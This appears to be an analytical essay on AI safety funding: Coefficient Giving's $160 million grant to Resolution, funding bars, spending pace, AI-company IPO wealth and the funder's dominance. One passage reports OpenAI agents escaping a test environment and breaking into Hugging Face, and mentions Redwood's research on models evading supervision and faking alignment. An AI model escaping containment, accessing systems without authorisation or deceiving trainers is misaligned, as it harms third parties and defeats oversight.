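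AI companies mostly make models safer by changing their training and testing the result. Resolution's founders want principled reasons to expect that a model which behaves well in tests will also behave well in situations nobody can test. One approach is to develop a better theory of how neural networks learn. Another is to prove that a training method, given enough training and data, reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level. The founders hope to prove this under simplifying assumptions, and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as they can. They don't expect to prove it for real neural networks.

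They argue for a single large organisation mainly because they don't think any one of these approaches is highly likely to work alone. For example, Timaeus's theory might show when to intervene in training, while the British team's work on supervising very capable systems might show what to change. Resolution argues that if superintelligence arrives within a few years, separate groups that swap ideas every six months would have very few exchanges before then. A single organisation can also pay once for the security that an AI company may demand before it shares an unreleased model.

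Resolution describes the terms in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The base is $108 million, including a small budget for grants to other researchers and for shared infrastructure for the field. The remaining $52 million depends on a combination of hiring success and computing needs. Coefficient Giving is the only funder for now, and took six weeks from the first conversation to confirm the grant. As Resolution describes them, the conditions concern whether it can use the extra money. It doesn't specify whether the research also has to be going well.

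TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* refers to the $36,566,000 that Coefficient Giving awarded Redwood in November 2025. In September 2026, the funder described a recent recommendation of more than $70 million for Redwood over the next two years. These are most likely separate grants, but Coefficient Giving has not said whether the newer total includes unspent money from the older one. Adding them to get $107 million may therefore count some of the money twice.

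Redwood studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to escape supervision, and how a model might pretend to accept its training. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two researchers from METR then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. After an incident like this, an AI company needs outsiders who can start immediately, and Redwood could send one because it already had money and staff.

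Epoch's grant is more than double the total the funder gave it over the previous four years. The funder's average annual support has risen from less than $8.5 million to almost $23 million. This increase fits Epoch's plan to triple its capacity, and there is little sign that the larger grant simply replaces money from other donors.

### Paying for computing and people

Resolution will spend much of the new money on computing power because it wants AI systems to do a large share of its mathematics and run many of its experiments. It does not plan any large training runs.

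A rough calculation shows how large that share could be. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff in two years. If it averages 35 people over those two years, at a generous $600,000 each per year, it will spend $42 million on staff. That leaves $66 million of the base for computing, grants to others and later years, before any conditional money arrives.

A funder with too few teams to support has good reason to favour this kind of spending, because an organisation can double its computing budget much faster than it can find and train twice as many managers. But people can check results only so quickly, so past a certain point more computing would only produce more unchecked work. Resolution's founders acknowledge that AI systems make mistakes, that errors in judgement about what to research are very hard to catch, and that automated research may not work in time.

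Higher salaries are the other large cost. Tailwind tells founders to budget enough for salaries to compete for top talent. Resolution offers salaries well above the usual rates at non-profits and universities, but won't match the shares that AI companies give their staff. An extra $200,000 a year may be well worth paying for a researcher who would otherwise be making AI more capable.

The case for higher pay is weaker when the recruit already works on safety elsewhere, because the pay then moves people between employers and forces other non-profits to raise their own salaries. Resolution's founding team came entirely from a government safety institute and a safety non-profit. Its leaders have worked at AI companies, but the argument that the pay adds researchers to the field would be stronger if the next 50 hires came from those companies or from university mathematics departments.

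### One grant of $160 million or 90 ordinary ones

With Resolution's $160 million, Coefficient Giving could have made about 90 grants of its average 2025 size. At 40 hours each, investigating them would have taken three people a year of grant work. Even a 300-hour investigation of Resolution would have taken a twelfth of that time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund made 89 grants totaling $35 million in 2025, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*. At that pace, it would need more than four years to give away $160 million.

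Many small grants are more likely than one large grant to produce something exceptional, provided that enough good teams exist. Suppose that each $2 million grant has a 2% chance of an exceptional result, independent of the others, and that a single $160 million grant has a 30% chance. These probabilities are invented. The last column shows how many times as valuable as a small grant's success the large grant's success would have to be for the two choices to be equal on average.

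| Good teams available at $2M each | Chance of at least one exceptional result | Average number of exceptional results | Value needed from the large grant's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80% | 1.6 | 5.3 times |
| 40 | 55% | 0.8 | 2.7 times |
| 20 | 33% | 0.4 | 1.3 times |

If 80 good teams are waiting, the large organisation has to achieve something that dozens of small ones could not, but if there are only 20, it just has to be somewhat better. The best argument for very large grants is therefore the same shortage of teams that led staff to look for founders, and it will weaken if Tailwind succeeds. The table also slightly overstates the case for the large grant, because a funder that finds only 20 good teams spends $40 million and still has the other $120 million, which keeps most of its value for next year.

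Resolution describes itself as a portfolio in which a handful of research directors choose their own topics and staff. This protects it if one theory turns out to be wrong, but gives less protection against bad management, a dispute among the founders or a funder changing its mind, any of which would affect every project at once. FAR.AI spread the risk of losing a funder by raising its $30 million of commitments in 2025 from several funders, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

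A funder also learns from small grants whom to trust with larger ones. In August 2023, four people who distribute money through Manifund gave a total of $143,000 to start Timaeus. Less than three years later, its founders helped create Resolution. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) uses this story to raise money, so it naturally features a success. But without some early grant of this kind, Coefficient Giving would have had much less evidence about half of Resolution's founding team. If a funder stopped making small grants to save time, it would have fewer candidates for large grants a few years later.

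Tailwind's stages preserve this sequence. Ten pre-seed grants of $1 million would cost a sixteenth of the Resolution grant. If only two led to good organisations, the funder would have spent $5 million per good organisation, plus a good deal of staff time.

Large grants look riskier in politics than in research, because a clumsy advocacy group can turn politicians against a cause that many other groups share, while an alignment laboratory that grows too fast mostly wastes its own budget. In *The Flood*, Leicht worries about what will happen when newly rich AI employees start giving to policy groups. Washington has only a handful of AI safety advocacy organisations, mostly with similar tactics, and he expects a forceful backlash if donors push them past their limits. He would rather build a wider range of groups before the money arrives.

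### Fast growth and ideas that belong to the funder

To grow from seven founders to 60 staff in two years, Resolution would have to double in size about every eight months. At that pace, roughly two-thirds of its employees at any time would have joined within the past year. Resolution would need managers to choose these recruits, settle them in and notice when a project is going badly, and managers who understand AI safety are already scarce. Tsimerman's Mathematical AI Safety Institute plans to grow even faster, with 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and 30 to 100 by September 2027.

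Resolution's research directors will run fairly independent groups, and it doesn't plan to hire people who still need a lot of supervision. Both are sensible defences, but the second shifts the problem to other organisations, which will have to train junior researchers while Resolution recruits some of the people who could have taught them. The founders acknowledge that they may reduce opportunities for younger researchers and add to the shortage of experienced people who can start organisations.

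Resolution's founders left the alignment team at Britain's AI Security Institute, which had run a £30 million research programme, and they planned to recruit more of its members. Alexander Berger has argued that philanthropy should help to supply safeguards partly because the British and American state institutes struggle to keep their staff, and his organisation now funds one of the places those staff go. The founders may well have left anyway, since they had launched Resolution before the grant became public, but an estimate of the grant's value should subtract whatever the institute can no longer do. The same applies to the funder's own recruiting. Coefficient Giving hired Caleb Watney to run its American policy work from the Institute for Progress, a think tank he had co-founded and co-led.

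A grantmaker can limit this damage by asking, before approaching someone, who would take over their current job. If nobody could, it may be better to pay for a deputy first and start the new organisation a year later, or to run the new project within their current employer.

When a funder designs a project, a founder may accept the idea because it comes with money, and then keep following the plan after it has stopped making sense. Coefficient Giving seems aware of this risk, since it reshapes projects around the people who will run them and tells Tailwind's applicants that the best founders bring their own conviction. A useful test is to ask candidates what is wrong with the plan, because someone with no objections probably hasn't thought about it enough to lead the project for five years.

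The grantmaker can also become too attached. Someone who spent months finding a gap, designing an organisation and persuading a person to leave a good job to run it is badly placed to decide two years later that the organisation should close. A typical grant now has only one approver besides the investigator, so that approver matters a great deal when the funder's own staff created the project up for renewal. Giving the renewal to a grantmaker who had no part in starting the project would be safer still.

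Redwood is the best precedent for giving a new research group a lot of money early. Open Philanthropy described it as a new institution in 2021, when it recommended four grants totalling $9,420,000, according to the copy of the grant record on Longterm Wiki. Redwood went on to do some of the best-known research in the field. But Resolution's base grant alone is more than 11 times as large, and the funder had several years to watch Redwood's work before it offered $70 million. With Resolution, it has the founders' earlier careers to judge by. Irving played an important part in developing the training from human feedback that AI companies now rely on, and his colleague Daniel Murfet gave up a tenured post in mathematics to work on alignment. These are good reasons to expect strong research, but they don't show that the founders can run an organisation of 80 people.

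## Deciding how much to spend and how good a grant must be

Coefficient Giving could have spent Resolution's $160 million on other projects or kept it for a later year. It uses a funding bar, the standard a grant must meet, to make such choices consistently. Setting the bar too low uses up money that better projects will need later, and setting it too high leaves money idle.

Money limits a funder only when it has to turn away projects that its staff have assessed and want to support. Open Philanthropy rarely had to do this in the early years of its AI work. Berger wrote in 2023 that the size and number of good opportunities had mostly limited its longtermist spending, which made up about 30% of its giving through 2022. By then longtermist fields could absorb more, and AI safety began to compete with global health for the same money.

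### What the next dollar is worth

Open Philanthropy expresses its bar for global health grants as a number, which was about 2,000x in early 2024. This meant that each dollar had to do as much good as giving $2,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. For a health programme, this is roughly one extra year of healthy life for every $50. In its main accounts of the AI work, Open Philanthropy mentions a bar but gives no such number.

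Staff still need a way to judge how the bar should move when a field gains or loses money. Where they lack clear data, according to Berger, they assume by default that returns are logarithmic:

*V = k × ln(F)*

*value of the next dollar = k / F*

Here *V* is the good that a field's funding does, *F* is the total that all funders spend in the field, and *k* reflects how many good opportunities the field has. If funding falls from $200 million to $100 million, the next dollar does twice as much good, because funders have had to drop better projects. Doubling a field's funding adds the same value whether it starts at $50 million or $500 million.

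The formula assumes that funders choose the best projects first and that the supply of projects doesn't change with the amount of funding. It also assumes that money is what the projects lack. If grantmakers have no time to place an extra dollar, that dollar adds nothing this year, whatever the value of *k / F*.

Projects that staff create themselves don't fit the formula well either. In his 2026 letter, Berger wrote that many of the organisation's best grants had been far above the bar, but nobody could have funded them until staff recruited a founder or helped build the grantee. He wanted staff to spend less effort comparing marginal dollars and more on ambitious goals. He still valued the bar because a funder that supports whatever clears it stays open to grantees who know more than its staff do.

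### Spending more with a higher bar

In 2022 Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about half, largely because the price of Meta shares dropped. By March 2024 they had recovered half of the loss, which left them about 25% lower than at the end of 2021. Open Philanthropy had also expected FTX's Future Fund to eventually give tens of billions of dollars to work on catastrophic risks, a forecast that Berger later called very wrong. FTX's collapse in November 2022 cut Open Philanthropy's estimate of future funding for this work by more than half, so by the formula the value of the next dollar more than doubled.

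Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in these areas while it reconsidered its bar for grants, though it still made some urgent grants and honoured earlier promises. It lifted the pause in early 2023. After a longer review, it decided to keep a higher bar and to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, if it could find enough grants that met the bar.

An invented example shows how these two decisions, which may seem contradictory, fit together. A funder gives $100 million a year to AI safety and $400 million to global health, and a second donor gives another $100 million a year to AI safety. Returns are logarithmic in both fields, and the funder has divided its money so that the last dollar does equal good in each. Then the second donor stops giving, and the funder divides its money again by the same rule.

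| Situation | Funder's AI giving | All AI funding | Funder's health giving | Bar compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $100M | $200M | $400M | 1 |
| Second donor disappears | $167M | $167M | $333M | 1.2 times |
| Funder's budget also falls by a quarter | $125M | $125M | $250M | 1.6 times |
| Funder's budget also falls by half | $83M | $83M | $167M | 2.4 times |

The funder moves money into AI safety because good projects there have lost their other donor. It can't afford to replace that donor completely, so the weakest projects still go unfunded and the bar for grants rises. If its budget falls by 25%, it gives AI safety 25% more and raises its bar by 60%. If its budget halves, it has to cut its AI giving as well. As markets recovered, Open Philanthropy moved from something like the last row towards the one above it, so it was reasonable to pause first and expand later.

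Global health took more of the cut than the table suggests. Many health opportunities were close to the bar, so raising it slightly excluded a lot of them, while grants on catastrophic risks ranged from far above the bar to far below it. Open Philanthropy had planned to give $500 million to charities recommended by GiveWell in 2022, but gave $350 million and then cut its commitment to $100 million a year.

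Berger also kept the higher bar to avoid the "rashness and profligacy" of some grants from the years when FTX's promises made money seem plentiful. Open Philanthropy helped buy Wytham Abbey in that period, and later asked the owner to sell it because the venue no longer met the bar. Berger didn't think the change in the bar alone made the grant a mistake. When a funder's expected money halves, some of its old grants should look disappointing, and if none do, it was spending too cautiously.

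With hindsight, Open Philanthropy gave too little to AI safety in 2024. Its commitments to technical safety, security and field-building are on course to grow about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. If the whole field's giving grew at the same rate and opportunities stayed the same, a dollar in 2024 would have been worth about six times as much as one in 2026. But opportunities grew too. Berger estimated in 2024 that the set of grants above the bar had been growing by about 50% a year, though perhaps more slowly recently. Two more years at that rate would make the set 2.25 times as large, and a dollar in 2024 would still be worth more than two and a half times as much as one in 2026.

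A lower bar might not have helped much because, as Favaloro acknowledged, the technical team was short of both grantmakers and projects ready to start. The loss came mostly from hiring late, and the formula is more useful for measuring that loss than for working out how to avoid it.

### Why the funder wants to spend quickly

By late 2025 money was plentiful again. Good Ventures' assets had grown by roughly 50% since the end of 2023, and it wanted to give faster, according to Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025).

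Shorter timelines are one reason to spend sooner. The head of the organisation's AI and biosecurity work wrote in September 2026 that transformative AI might arrive within a few years, citing rapid progress in capabilities, AI agents that write software and AI companies' revenue growth. If it does, money saved for the 2030s may come too late to affect the outcome. Berger had also come to think that people who expected very capable AI to arrive early had predicted events better than he had, though he noted that extrapolating recent trends is also how financial bubbles form. Claire Zabel's team plans for early arrival, while Coefficient Giving's other AI teams spread their work across different timelines.

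Organisations also need time to grow. A group that receives $10 million now can hire managers and test its plans, and two years later may be able to use $30 million well. If it receives the $30 million with no warning, it may spend much of the money on hasty hiring.

The third reason is that Coefficient Giving expects new donors, many of them made rich by shares in AI companies. If those donors are going to fund the field generously in 2028, Coefficient Giving has less reason to save money for that year. It applied this reasoning most openly to global health in July 2026. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that Coefficient Giving raised that year's commitment from $175 million to $1 billion and lowered its health bar from about 2,000x to about 1,000x, so it would now pay $100 for a year of healthy life. If returns are logarithmic and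 the set of opportunities is fixed, a funder should halve its bar when it expects twice as much money.

### A field whose funding is expected to triple

Suppose a field receives $1 billion this year and will receive $3 billion next year. The last dollar next year will do only a third as much good as the last dollar this year. Funders as a group would do best to move $1 billion from next year to this year, so that each year has $2 billion. If one funder controls $500 million of next year's money, it should spend all of it now. The field would then have $1.5 billion this year and $2.5 billion next year, and the last dollar this year would still do about 1.7 times as much good as the last dollar next year.

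The advantage of spending now shrinks if the field's opportunities grow along with its money, or if the expected money might not come. The table shows the average value of a dollar saved for next year, compared with $1.00 for a dollar spent now.

| What the funder expects next year | Value of a saved dollar |
|---|---|
| Funding triples | $0.33 |
| Funding triples and opportunities double | $0.67 |
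| Funding is equally likely to triple or stay the same | $0.67 |
| Funding is equally likely to triple or fall by half | $1.17 |

Saving is better in the last case, even though the funder expects the field to have 75% more money on average. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) defends faster spending partly by arguing that future funding is as likely to be much larger than expected as to be low or zero. With logarithmic returns, these two possibilities don't cancel out, because a saved dollar is worth a little less than expected if the field turns out to be rich but much more if it turns out to be poor.

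Timelines can reverse the result again. If transformative AI is five years away and a year's delay reduces a grant's value by 20%, the saved dollar in the last row is worth $0.93, and spending now is slightly better. If it is 20 years away and the delay reduces the grant's value by 5%, the saved dollar is worth $1.11, and saving is still better. Two funders who agree on the financial assumptions can therefore reasonably disagree about how fast to spend if their timelines differ.

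### How much new money, and when

Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger calculated in an interview (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*) that donors would give about $40 billion a year if they spent a tenth of this annually. He compared that to four or five Gates Foundations, though it is less than 10% of American giving. Fortune (2026) cited a lower estimate of roughly $300 billion over several years. Berger said he had "basically no idea" how much would come to Coefficient Giving, because Anthropic's donors would each decide for themselves.

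Only Anthropic has listed so far. It began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after selling shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including all the shares it may still have to issue. The seven founders' combined stake of about 10% was worth nearly $150 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). OpenAI has postponed its listing to the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the company is trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after weak interest led it to lower both targets. It had raised about $11 billion of this by early December, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026).

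Most of Anthropic's shareholders can't sell much yet. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, but the sale terms restrict most holders for up to 180 days and the founders for up to 365 (The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026)). Some restrictions start to lift on 15 December. The largest release will come after Anthropic reports its first-quarter results, or on 17 May 2027 at the latest (*Anthropic Aktie*, an article on a German investors' site). The founders also sold more than 23 million shares in the offering (WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026)), which would have brought them about $1.9 billion.

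Anthropic's founders have promised to donate 80% of their shares. The company will also put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which may fund non-profits, direct payments to groups of people, and help for workers affected by AI. It won't use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, these promises and the company's matching of employee donations commit about 20% of its shares to public purposes, but nobody has said how much will go to AI safety.

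Coefficient Giving says the money it expects depends on three uncertain numbers: what the shares are worth, how much of that value donors soon give away, and how much of their giving goes to a particular field. At the offer price, the founders' pledge is worth about $120 billion. If they gave away a tenth of this each year, and a tenth of those gifts went to AI safety, the field would receive $1.2 billion a year, more than enough to double Coefficient Giving's 2026 total. If the share price halved and only 2% of the gifts went to AI safety, the field would receive $120 million a year. Both cases are plausible, and organisations should plan very differently for each.

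### Reasons to hold some money back

The most immediate objection is that having money doesn't mean a field can use it well. Hazell estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people worked as AI safety grantmakers. If the field had $3 billion a year to spend, each of them would have to place an average of $50 million to $100 million a year. *What should we do about all this AI money?*, an editorial in the magazine Asterisk, argues that the technology industry has a mixed record of handling windfalls, with the FTX years as a recent example. Open Philanthropy lowered its own bar for grants in those years because money seemed abundant, and Coefficient Giving now risks making the same mistake.

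Berger seemed aware of this in March, when he wrote that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026 because he would rather build organisations that could grow in later years. By September, AI giving was on course to nearly triple. The new organisations and the surge in giving may both turn out well, but they require time from the same staff.

A funder that waits also learns more. By early 2025, better AI models had made experiments on safety much more useful, so a dollar saved from 2016 could pay for research that nobody could have done earlier. But delaying every grant would have harmed the field, because the researchers who now run those experiments first needed training and jobs. The case for waiting is therefore stronger for research on systems that don't exist yet than for grants that help people and institutions prepare.

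The last danger is that AI share prices fall. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and dropped to $73.85 the following week. They had recovered to about $106 by 30 November, according to *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026). Larger falls would be normal. The investment firm Truist studied 32 of the biggest listings ever, and more than half lost at least 50% at some point in their first year, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026).

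Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' value. If that value collapsed, new donors might give little and existing ones might cut back, as in the last row of the table on saving. Saved money would then be most valuable, but only if it were held in assets that hadn't also fallen. If the reserve lost half its value too, a saved dollar would be worth $0.67 on average instead of $1.17, and spending now would be better. So a funder that wants a reserve should hold it outside AI and technology shares. Dustin Moskovitz has been gradually reducing his exposure to Meta, which helps reduce this risk.

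A crash might also come with slower AI progress, which would leave more time to prepare and make the need for the lost money less urgent. But investors can lose a lot of money on a technology that keeps improving, so the funder shouldn't count on this.

Coefficient Giving responds to the uncertainty by acting on what it knows now and correcting course later. Correcting course is easier for the funder than for its grantees. A funder can cut its budget in a month, while an organisation that has tripled its staff has to dismiss people, some of whom left good jobs to join. FTX's grantees went through this in 2022. Coefficient Giving can reduce the risk to grantees by promising only money that Good Ventures already has, and by telling them how much of their growth depends on donors who haven't started giving.

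### How good are the estimates?

A bar is useful only if staff can tell which grants clear it. Coefficient Giving and GiveWell tested this in global health by assessing samples of each other's grants. They nearly agreed on GiveWell's grants, with Coefficient Giving's estimates averaging 1.11 times GiveWell's in 2025. For Coefficient Giving's own grants, which include more policy work and research, its estimates were 1.27 times GiveWell's in 2022 and about three times in 2025. The grants and researchers differed between the two years, so the disagreement may not have grown. But a threefold difference is larger than the twofold change Coefficient Giving made when it halved its bar in 2026. AI safety grants are usually harder to assess than these, so small adjustments to the AI bar probably mean very little.

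Open Philanthropy also checked its staff's forecasts. Grant investigators can add predictions to their case for a grant, such as a 70% chance that the grantee will have staff in two more countries by a certain date. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) examined 2,850 such predictions across all the organisation's causes. About half concerned events within two years. By March 2022, 1,345 were ready for scoring, and staff had judged 743 of them true or false.

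Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the predictions they make with 70% confidence come true. Staff were reasonably well calibrated. They did worst on predictions made with more than 90% confidence, only slightly more than half of which came true. But staff had scored just eight of these predictions, which is weak evidence of general overconfidence. Investigators who want a grant approved also have a reason to sound certain.

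The Brier score measures accuracy more fully. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting a true prediction as 1 and a false one as 0. Someone who gives a 70% chance to an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and scores 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always saying 50% earns 0.25. The staff's average was 0.217, which breaks down as

*0.250 (uncertainty) + 0.004 (poor calibration) − 0.037 (resolution) = 0.217.*

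Resolution measures how well the forecasts separated events that happened from those that didn't, and its highest possible value here was 0.25. Staff knew roughly how uncertain they were but were not very good at telling which predictions would come true. According to Prieto, they made most forecasts in seconds or minutes, and spending much longer probably wouldn't improve accuracy enough to justify the time. That may be right for a funder short of staff time.

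The results could be too favourable, because investigators chose what to predict and usually scored their own answers. Many predictions also remained unscored until the grant came up for renewal. Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to have published a newer study. GiveWell later examined 198 resolved forecasts out of 660 made between 2021 and 2023. It found its score reasonable but concluded that it had a lot of work to do before the exercise was really useful.

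Even perfect forecasts of this kind would not show that AI grants reduce risk. An investigator might correctly predict that a laboratory will hire five researchers, publish two papers and earn a renewal. But the risk falls only if the research is right, an AI company uses it, and the company wouldn't have found something equally good without the grant. In one published example, staff gave an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant, which was a prediction of their own later opinion.

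Open Philanthropy may never be able to check two of its most important judgements: what difference a grant makes, and what will happen ten or more years from now. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts*, wrote that decisions depend on what would happen both with and without a grant, but the funder sees only one of these outcomes. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that past long-range forecasting exercises offered few lessons, partly because the forecasts were often too vague to check.

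Staff could still make more informative forecasts about a grant's value, such as whether an AI company will adopt a method within two years, and ask someone outside the team to score them. They could make the same forecasts for applicants they reject. If rejected projects go ahead with other funding and do as well as the funded ones, the bar is not separating good projects from weaker ones.

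## Working as the largest funder in the field

AI safety projects that Coefficient Giving turns down often can't get funding elsewhere, because no other donor has come close to it in size. This increases the harm done if its funding bar shuts out good projects. In the 2024 online discussion *An update from Good Ventures*, Berger called this reliance on one funder a "structural risk". He thought the problem was worst in work on catastrophic risks.

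### How large a share

A 2026 guide to AI safety funders estimates what each one gives and how many of its staff work on AI safety.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1,000M | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | 13 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | 8 |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | 8 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | 2 |
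| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $10M | $10M | 1 |
| Manifund | $6M | $6M | 1 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $3M | $3M | 1 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | 2 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20M | 2 |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $4M | 1 |
| Total | $554M | $1,793M | 109 |

Longview advises large donors and runs funds of its own. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Macroscopic is a Swiss non-profit concerned with AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. The guide gives only one annual figure each for the Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, so the table uses each fund's figure for both years.

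Coefficient Giving's share on these figures is

*2025: 400 / 554 = 72%*

*2026: 1,000 / 1,793 = 56%.*

The $400 million comes from public grant lists. If we use the $351 million that Coefficient Giving reported for technical safety, security and field-building, and add the governance team's $140 million, the 2025 share rises to 76%. Some money also appears twice. For example, the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund, and Coefficient Giving pays for part of BlueDot's work. This has little effect, because removing the Tactical Opportunities Fund, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund from the 2025 total would raise Coefficient Giving's share only to 75%.

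The 2026 share is much less certain. The guide's figure for Longview is based on doubling Longview's growth in the first half of the year, and its figure for the OpenAI Foundation is partly a guess based on a plan to give $1 billion across all the foundation's causes. If both gave half as much as expected, Coefficient Giving's share would be 67%. The other funders' totals also include work outside AI safety. Longview supports projects on nuclear weapons, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* sets aside 30% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement.

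The table leaves out the Alignment Project, which is based in the AI Security Institute, a British government body, and combines public, philanthropic and company money. It has £27 million for alignment research, and its first round funded 60 of more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Including the project would lower Coefficient Giving's 2026 share by about one percentage point.

Coefficient Giving supplied roughly three-quarters of the field's philanthropic money in 2025 and will probably supply between 55% and 67% in 2026. Its influence may fall more slowly than its share. The OpenAI Foundation expects each of its two AI staff to grant about $125 million, compared with $14 million for each of Coefficient Giving's 70. Two people can't investigate enough projects themselves to grant that much, so they will probably rely heavily on what other funders have concluded.

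### Mistakes that nobody else corrects

When one funder supplies most of the money, a gap in its staff can leave part of the field without support. In 2025 Berger acknowledged that for several years no one at Open Philanthropy had been clearly responsible for work on AI information security, such as preventing thieves from copying a model. The organisation had recognised early on that the subject was important. If the field had had five funders of equal size, the same vacancy would have removed a fifth of its potential support.

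Technical safety in 2024 is a more serious example. Open Philanthropy, disappointed with its earlier grants, was slow to notice that better AI models had made the research more useful. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has recommended grants three times for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, an independent funder. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, he recalled that he had struggled to find worthy applications in 2021 but found plenty in 2024. A year later, many good applicants had grown to need more money than the fund could give.

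His account supports Open Philanthropy's early diagnosis, since he found the same shortage of projects in 2021, but it suggests the diagnosis was out of date by 2024. The comparison is rough because he was looking at a wider range of work than Open Philanthropy's technical team and his standards differ from theirs. Even if the Survival and Flourishing Fund was right, its budget of about $35 million a year could not make up for a larger funder's caution.

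### What grantees feel free to say

A grantee can become wary of criticising its funder without being threatened. Suppose a group with a $2 million budget gets 80% of it from one funder, and its director thinks public criticism would raise the chance of losing that grant by five percentage points. The expected cost of criticising the funder is $80,000. If the funder supplied 25% of the budget, the expected cost would be $25,000. The director may be wrong about the risk, but has little reason to find out by criticising the funder.

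In the 2024 discussion, Moskovitz accepted that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", but said he did not intend it and would try to reduce it. He was relying on the word of Oliver Habryka of LessWrong, one of the funder's harshest critics, so his admission adds little independent evidence. Another participant with information about Open Philanthropy's staff declined to name any sources and preferred to keep the account anonymous.

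In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser replied to similar complaints later that year. He said his team was happy to support people who criticised it, and shared a colleague's list of staff and grantees who had criticised leading AI companies. The list wrongly included two journalists whose publication Open Philanthropy had never funded. Even without that mistake, it would not have addressed the complaint. Habryka agreed that Open Philanthropy tolerated criticism of itself, but thought that people could easily lose a grant for criticising Good Ventures or Moskovitz.

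Habryka's own case is mixed evidence. He told Moskovitz publicly that the combined portfolio was "quite bad for the world", around the time his organisation lost its funding. Two years later, Moskovitz planned to distribute about $5 million through a grantmaking platform that Habryka had built. But Habryka is unusually well known, and a young researcher couldn't count on the same treatment.

Even grantees who speak openly can shape their proposals around what they think the funder wants, based on its list of priorities. Berger warned in 2026 against a funder that thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors. The risk grows as his staff design more projects themselves. A grantee often knows its own subject better than the funder does, but it is less likely to say so when it has nobody else to ask for money.

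### Why other donors hold back

Open Philanthropy was itself slow to start on lead poisoning, partly because another funder seemed to be dealing with it. After it received the 2021 report on lead, its staff noticed that GiveWell was already making grants and reasoned that GiveWell "had it covered", as Berger later explained. A small donor looking at AI safety has much more reason to think the same about Coefficient Giving.

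The small donor may also be right that a gift would change nothing. Suppose the largest funder has promised a project $500,000 and another donor then offers $100,000. If the largest funder reduces its grant by $100,000, the project gains nothing, and the second donor has in effect given the money to the largest funder. Open Philanthropy subtracted another funder's smaller grant from its own grant to one AI researcher, who thought this entirely reasonable because he needed a fixed amount for a fixed period of work. For an organisation that could use both sums, a fairer rule would be to subtract only half of the second donor's gift. The project in the example would then receive $550,000, and the second donor would have some reason to give.

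Mowshowitz objects to donors who insist on being the "funder of last resort" and wait to see whether a project is desperate, because this rewards organisations for putting their most important work in danger. He also warns of information cascades, in which each donor follows what the previous one seems to have concluded. A refusal by the largest funder can start such a cascade. In the discussion of Good Ventures' decision, one participant said they knew several people who had thought they should divide their own money or time the way Open Philanthropy divided its budget.

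Habryka more directly accuses Open Philanthropy of discouraging attempts to widen the field's funding. He had helped build the Survival and Flourishing Fund's system for choosing grants, and then created Lightspeed Grants to bring in donors besides Tallinn. He says that Open Philanthropy's staff and people close to them made him feel he was wasting his time, and that after six months of delay they refused to pay for Lightspeed's development and never asked what it would cost. Another participant thought it natural to leave such a project to Tallinn, because a second system that depended on Open Philanthropy would hardly have been independent.

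That is a reasonable argument against supplying the money for grants, but Habryka had asked only for development and running costs. Moskovitz was sorry to hear that staff might have dissuaded Habryka, and took much of the responsibility for the lost time. He said FTX's arrival had felt like the start of a field with several large funders, and after FTX collapsed he became fixated on finding other large funders.

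### Good Ventures leaves some areas

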